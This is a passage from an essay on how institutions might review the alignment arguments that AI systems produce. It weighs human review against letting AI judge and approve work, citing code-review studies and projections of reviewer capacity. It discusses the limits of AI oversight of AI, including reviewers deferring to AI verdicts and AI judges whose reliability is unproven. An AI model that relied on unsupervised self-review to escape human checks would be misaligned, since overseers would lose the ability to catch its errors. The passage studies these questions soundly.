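The more serious objection is that some correct arguments may be impossible to simplify. Bowkis and colleagues think aligning systems far more capable than people could require concepts humans can't follow. A rule that people must be able to check every argument would then exclude the solution. The rule would still be sensible for now, because an institution that can't tell which incomprehensible arguments are correct gains little by accepting them all.

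### Accepting the AI's judgement

The last option is to let AI systems decide which arguments are good enough to rely on. It is the only option that can keep up with 1,000 arguments a week, and it could work better than tired people approving work without reading it. The software company had largely moved this way by the end of the study, when it began letting AI approve some changes automatically, and its revert rate didn't rise.

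Other programmers seem to be moving the same way. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review partly because they have more changes to get through. A quarter of the developers surveyed use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention. They still do the reviewing, but they may never look closely at changes the AI rates as unimportant.

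AI systems can also do some alignment research well where benchmarks or automated audits can measure success. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that such results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Most conceptual arguments about much stronger systems are research of that kind. For example, developers could train an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design a better one. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the system won't learn to measure it reliably from them.

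Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. This standard seems too strict, since human review wouldn't meet it either. Reviewers in the BMJ trial missed about 70% of the major errors. A better reason to keep people involved is that they are less likely than another AI system to make the same mistakes as the AI author. This advantage disappears if people defer to the AI's verdict, so an institution that wants a human check has to give reviewers enough time to disagree.

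It makes sense to delegate review first where mistakes do little harm and will come to light, such as when choosing which of several similar experiments to run. Delegation is much riskier for a premise that supports a whole safety assessment, because a wrong verdict may go unnoticed until after deployment. People would still review the hardest arguments, but they would have far fewer to review.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural, and that progress depends on building institutions' capacity to do and use the research. It rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable. Some forecasters rely on this assumption when they expect a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which AI systems do most of the alignment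 work.

The software company's experience partly supports this view. Its AI tools helped double each developer's output in less than a year, while the number of reviewers grew much more slowly. But the company adapted within months by handing much of the reviewing to AI. If smarter AI could judge conceptual questions as reliably as the best experts, alignment researchers could do the same, and the shortage of human reviewers would matter much less. People would first need some way to establish that the AI judges were that reliable.

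An institution needs to organise its reviewers before the critical period starts. In 6 to 12 months, the ten-person team could review about 290 to 580 arguments, while AI systems writing 1,000 a week would produce 26,000 to 52,000. Recruiting more reviewers, teaching them the subject and agreeing on who has the authority to stop a release could easily take most of that time.
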